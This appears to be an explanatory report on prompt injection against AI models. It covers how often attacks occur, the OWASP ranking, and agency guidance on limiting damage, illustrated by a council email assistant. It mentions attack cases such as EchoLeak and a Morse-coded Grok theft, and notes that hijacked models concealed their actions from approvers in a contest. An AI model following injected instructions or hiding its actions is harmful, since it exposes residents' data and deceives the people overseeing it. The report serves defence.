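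People try prompt injection when the reward is obvious. Job applicants have tried it, and so did the Grok thief, who could move a wallet's tokens with a public post. If few attackers are trying because few systems offer such a direct reward, attacks could rise quickly as companies let agents handle money and confidential files.

Good defences could also keep the number of attempts low, but that would not explain why criminals ignore the many poorly protected systems. There is good evidence that attempts on public pages are few. The larger uncertainty is about email and shared documents, which were the routes in several of the most serious demonstrations. Nobody has published a count of attempts through them, so the claim that attempts are few overall is a guess.

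### Do the experts overrate it?

Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition of OWASP's list, so voters in 2026 already knew its usual position. Its name is well known, and a demonstration is easy to understand and repeat. People may overestimate a danger under these conditions.

The treatment of misinformation suggests that voters have a blind spot. Mend.io, which sells application security tools, argues that practitioners think mainly about attackers, while the most expensive recorded failures involved no attacker. Wang and colleagues' collection supports the point about attackers, but OWASP's ranking counts records rather than losses, so it cannot show which failures cost the most.

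People outside OWASP's community do not always put prompt injection first. In Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, an undated poll of 169 people, only 13% chose it among their immediate concerns, which put it seventh of ten. Insecure output handling came first with 40%, and the category that replaced it is now last on OWASP's list. In the Irish survey of public bodies, only one of 12 respondents appeared to be very concerned about prompt injection. These polls suggest that first place depends partly on who votes, but both are small and self-selected, and Gartner's used categories from OWASP's 2023 edition.

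Some people involved with the list also have a commercial interest in AI security. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and the sponsors that OWASP (2026) announced in September include companies that sell protection for AI systems. This interest is a reason for caution, but it doesn't clearly favour ranking prompt injection first, because the same companies can sell protection against excessive agency or data leaks.

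Practitioners may also have knowledge that is missing from the databases. Someone who tests AI products for a living may have broken into dozens of them under confidentiality agreements, and none of those tests would appear in OWASP's data. Such tests are good evidence that the weakness is widespread, but they are a poor guide to how often criminals exploit it.

Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec project, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about and work on, while the incident data measure what has caused harm. A developer choosing an application's essential safeguards has good reason to follow the vote. An insurer pricing a policy on last year's claims would want the incident record and would also need to know the cost of each incident.

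## How do agencies tell organisations to assess and limit the risk?

Agencies advise organisations to assume that some injected instructions will work, and to limit the damage those instructions can do. An organisation would first list what its system can read and do. It would then remove some permissions, restrict and monitor the rest, and decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. No agency sets out this exact sequence, but the agencies' separate recommendations fit into it.

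The most formal source is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard (EN 304 223) that the standards organisation ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. It covers AI security in general and mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction. Its examples of attacks to consider in threat modelling all concern training data, so an organisation that looked only at those examples would miss prompt injection.

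NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) draws mainly on the ETSI standard and turns it into questions that a small public body can work through. The Irish guidelines are advisory, whereas the ETSI standard contains both requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should").

An invented example shows how the advice works. A council has 40,000 households and receives 50,000 external emails a year. Its AI assistant reads the shared inbox, searches old mail and every household's record, and can send email to any address. It can also edit records, including the bank details for refunds.

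### List what the system reads and what it can do

ETSI requires organisations to keep an inventory of their AI assets and the connections between them. The Center for Internet Security recommends listing the data, systems and tools that an AI platform can reach. For prompt injection, organisations also need to know who can write each piece of text that their AI assistants read.

Incoming emails and their attachments are obvious sources of untrusted text. Archived mail is another, because a malicious email can sit there until a search retrieves it, as in EchoLeak. Household records may also contain notes that residents typed into a web form, so a confidential record can still contain text from a stranger.

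NCSC-IE warns that a model processes everything in an uploaded file, including hidden text, tracked changes and metadata. In one of its worked examples, a department of about 500 people tells staff to upload only documents whose full contents they have inspected, which is hard to do by eye when text is hidden. A stronger protection in the example is that the assistant has no access to mailboxes or shared files and processes only what staff submit.

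Organisations can remove some sources of input. ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from functions a system does not need, such as a model's ability to read images when the application uses only text. If the council turned off image input, nobody could send its assistant an instruction inside a photograph.

The council then lists the assistant's tools and applies David C's rule that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. With that access, an attacker could copy all 40,000 records, redirect refunds and send fraudulent messages from a genuine council address.

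Under this rule, the council can assess the consequences of an injection without first estimating how often one would work. But it has to consider the tools together, because an attacker who controls both a tool that searches confidential records and a tool that sends email can steal the records, which neither tool would allow by itself.

### Cut the permissions

ETSI requires developers and operators to assess the risk of an AI system's permissions on other systems and grant only those it needs to function. Which permissions it needs depends on how its function is defined. If the council says the assistant's job is to settle refund requests, it can argue that the assistant needs to edit bank details.

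David C recommends a stricter test, in which a model reading someone's text keeps only that person's privileges. A member of the public cannot search the council's records, so the assistant should not be able to search them while it reads an email from that person.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of excessive permissions: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also warn about permissions that a system checks only once. In one scenario, a customer support agent keeps using approvals it received at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a connected scheduling component uses those approvals to manage customers' accounts, and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permission for each request would have made this attack harder.

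The council rebuilds its assistant along these lines:

- The assistant reads one email at a time and cannot search old mail.
- Ordinary code matches the sender's address to a household and gives the assistant only that household's record.
- The same code sends every reply to the address on file, whatever the model's output says.
- The assistant can propose a change to a record, but only a council officer can make it.

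This is looser than David C's test, because anyone can forge a sender's address. A stranger who forged a resident's address could make the assistant open that resident's record, but the reply would go to the resident. The stranger could still use an injection to make the reply misleading, for example by having it ask the resident to pay a bill into the wrong account. To reduce this risk, the council adds a fixed rule that blocks any reply containing a link or account number that is not on its list.

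### What the cuts achieve

Suppose 20 of the year's 50,000 emails contain a competent injection, and each has a 1% chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The council could cut permissions, buy a filter that stops 90% of attacks, or do both.

| Version of the assistant | Chance of at least one success in a year | Households affected by a success | Average households affected per year |
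|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 40,000 | About 7,300 |
| Original with filter | 2% | 40,000 | About 790 |
| Reduced permissions | 18% | 1 | About 0.2 |
| Reduced permissions with filter | 2% | 1 | About 0.02 |

The assistant with reduced permissions is just as easy to fool as the original, but a successful attack affects one household instead of all of them. A filter would have to stop all but one in 40,000 attacks to reduce the average as much without cutting permissions. The harm is also milder, because the resident receives a misleading message but the attacker does not receive the record.

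The cuts also help if the council has badly underestimated the number of attacks. With 2,000 malicious emails a year instead of 20, the original assistant would almost certainly expose every record, while the new one would send misleading replies to about 20 households.

These limits make the assistant less useful. It can no longer tell a resident what the council promised in an email last March. If the council receives 6,000 emails a year requesting changes to records, and an officer spends two minutes on each, it needs 200 hours of staff time for work that the original assistant did alone.

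### Two designs with fixed limits

David C advises developers to focus on safeguards that do not use a language model and that restrict what the system can do, instead of only trying to keep malicious text out. The post cites two 2025 papers on designing such systems.

The earlier paper, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced CaMeL, which divides the work between two models and a separate program with fixed rules. One model receives only the trusted user's request and writes a plan. The other has no tools and extracts details from the untrusted text. The program carries out the plan, tracks where each detail came from, and checks its rules before every action.

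Suppose a council officer asks such a system to send a resident the form requested in an email. The plan has three steps: open the email, extract the name of the form, and send that form to the address on file. An injection in the email can change which form the system sends, but it cannot add a fourth step that exports the council's records. If the email gives a new address for the reply, a rule against using addresses from emails can stop the system from sending the form there.

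If the rules are right and the program enforces them correctly, untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan or send data anywhere the rules forbid. But the second model may still extract false information, so the resident might get the wrong form, and a summary of a dishonest email might be false.

CaMeL requires extra work and makes an assistant less flexible. Someone has to write the rules, and a mistake in them can let an attack through. Many people want an assistant that can handle requests such as "do whatever this email asks", but CaMeL struggles with these because the first model has to plan before the system reads the email.

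The later paper, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes different architectures for different scenarios. Each limits what the system can do in exchange for protection, so developers can choose the one whose limits matter least to them.

One such architecture restricts the model to a fixed list of actions. The council's assistant, for example, might choose one of 12 standard replies instead of writing its own. An injected email could then make it choose the wrong reply, but could not make it do anything outside the list. The drawback is that a resident with an unusual problem gets a standard answer.

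Another approach has a separate run of the model read each document and return only a number or a yes or no. If a recruitment tool scored CVs this way, hidden text in one candidate's CV could raise that candidate's score but could not lower anyone else's. The tool could no longer compare two candidates' descriptions of similar jobs, because no run would include both.

NCSC-IE's second worked example applies a similar separation to a whole service. A department builds separate chatbots for the public and its caseworkers. The public chatbot can use only information cleared for release and runs in a separate security zone, so breaking into it does not give access to the internal material. It can direct people to the right process but cannot decide whether they are entitled to anything. The department also removes possible injections from documents before adding them to either system, but the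 separation still helps if this fails.

### When a person has to approve

Agencies differ on how firmly to require human approval. The Center for Internet Security wants it before an AI tool runs code or makes a high-impact change such as erasing data. NCSC-IE asks for it where the risk warrants it. ETSI recommends that systems make human oversight possible, and it requires technical measures to support that oversight if an organisation relies on it as a safeguard. David C's post does not mention human approval.

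The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the most detail. They want approval before actions such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because a hijacked agent could otherwise declare its own actions harmless.

Approval works badly when people have to give it too often. If council officers had to approve all 50,000 replies a year, they would face about 200 each working day. With 20 malicious emails a year and a 1% success rate, a successful injection would appear about once every five years, or once in 250,000 approvals. An officer who had approved thousands of harmless replies would have little reason to read the next one carefully. One-keypress approval, as in Cursor, makes it easier to approve without reading.

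The council can require approval for fewer changes and check each one more carefully. Suppose 500 of the 6,000 changes proposed each year involve a bank account. An officer could phone the resident about each of these, two per working day, using the number already on file. The call can expose a fraud even if the request looks convincing, because the resident will say they never made it.

Ordinary code should supply the details on the approval screen, because a hijacked model may conceal what it is doing, as some did in Gray Swan's contest. The screen should show the actual account number and the resident's name, which an officer can check, rather than a description such as "routine update to payment details".

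For actions with moderate stakes, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve the action instead of a person. This saves staff time, but attacks that work on one model often work on others, so agents that all read the same malicious email may all approve the fraudulent payment it requests.

The agencies also recommend making actions reversible. The council could notify the resident at once and wait three days before using a new bank account. If the resident reads the message in time, the council could then reverse a mistaken approval before any money is lost.

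### Filters and the products that sell them

David C warns against relying on filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who include the NCSC, recommend filters for prompt injection, but they say that input controls can only partly reduce the risk. They also recommend "deny lists", as limits on what agents do rather than on wording. Their advice therefore conflicts with David C's less than it seems to.

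A list of forbidden actions is more practical because a system has a limited number of tools. The council can block every deletion without predicting how an attacker might ask for one. But a list of permitted actions is usually safer, because if a developer forgets an entry, the system blocks something useful instead of allowing something harmful.

Filters that use a language model can recognise some rewordings, but an attacker can get past them with text that the main model can decode and the filter cannot. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that a filter has to work quickly, so it needs a faster and less capable model than the one it protects. A small filter might have missed the Morse code in the Grok theft, for example.

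False alarms are another cost. Suppose the council's filter catches 90% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a year it would catch 18 of the 20 attacks and also flag about 500 ordinary emails:

18 ÷ (18 + 500) ≈ 3.5%

About 28 in every 29 warnings would be false, and staff who checked them would soon expect each new one to be false. If the council blocked flagged emails automatically, about 500 residents a year would never get a reply.

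David C is more positive about marking outside content, for instance by enclosing it in tags, which can make an injection less likely to work. This takes little effort, so the council may as well do it, but an injection that succeeds could still do just as much harm.

David C also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. A supplier that advertises a 99% detection rate should be able to say which attacks it tested against and whether the attackers could adapt to the product, because Nasr and colleagues got past most of the defences they studied once they adapted their attacks.

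A cheap filter is still worth having once the council has cut the assistant's permissions. It becomes dangerous when a manager treats it as a reason not to cut them.

### Watch for failed attempts

ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs. The six recommendations in the Center for Internet Security's press release do not mention logs, but Help Net Security reports that the full paper's measures include regular log reviews.

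For prompt injection specifically, David C says developers may need to record all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. They should look for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack.

Reduced permissions make this kind of monitoring more useful. The council's new assistant has no reason to search old mail, so a blocked attempt to do so is a strong sign that something is wrong. If half of an attacker's attempts cause a blocked call, the chance that ten attempts cause none is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. Monitoring works less well with a widely sold assistant, because the attacker can practise on their own copy.

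Security staff also need to see warnings in time to act on them. In NCSC-IE's example of a simple office assistant, the security team reviews the log once a month. That may be enough for a tool that receives only what staff submit, but an assistant that can send out records could leak them all in an afternoon. The council therefore needs an automatic alert for blocked calls and a quick way to turn the assistant off. NCSC-IE's public chatbot has a tested kill switch for both the public and the internal version, and the Center for Internet Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) also calls for ways to contain an AI workflow quickly.

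A complete log of the assistant's input would contain residents' private emails, so the council has to protect it as carefully as the inbox. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes useful signals hard to find. They also advise giving agents no write access to logs, so that a hijacked agent cannot erase the evidence.

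The council has to repeat its tests when the supplier changes the model, because resistance to injection can rise or fall between versions. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new model and testing it again. Such changes affect the fixed limits on the council's assistant less, since ordinary code enforces them whichever model the supplier uses.

### Accept the remaining risk or drop the use

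ETSI accepts that AI systems will remain riskier than other software even with safeguards, and lets operators weigh the cost of further controls against the risk they are willing to take. But a developer that cannot resolve a threat must tell the operator, and the operator must tell the system's users.

David C says a language model may be the wrong tool if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest looking for a simpler solution first, which may mean removing a process that has little value.

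These positions could lead to different decisions about the council's rebuilt assistant. Under ETSI's standard, the council could run the assistant after documenting the risk and telling users about it. Under David C's test, the decision would depend on whether the council could tolerate an occasional misleading reply to a resident. The joint guidance would probably rule out giving the assistant access to household records, because they are sensitive even when it sees only one at a time.

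The council could satisfy all three by letting the assistant answer general questions from public information and moving refunds to an online form. Residents would log in and type their new account number into a box that accepts only digits. No language model would read the request, so an attacker could not use it for prompt injection. An officer would still phone to confirm the change, because someone could have stolen the resident's password.
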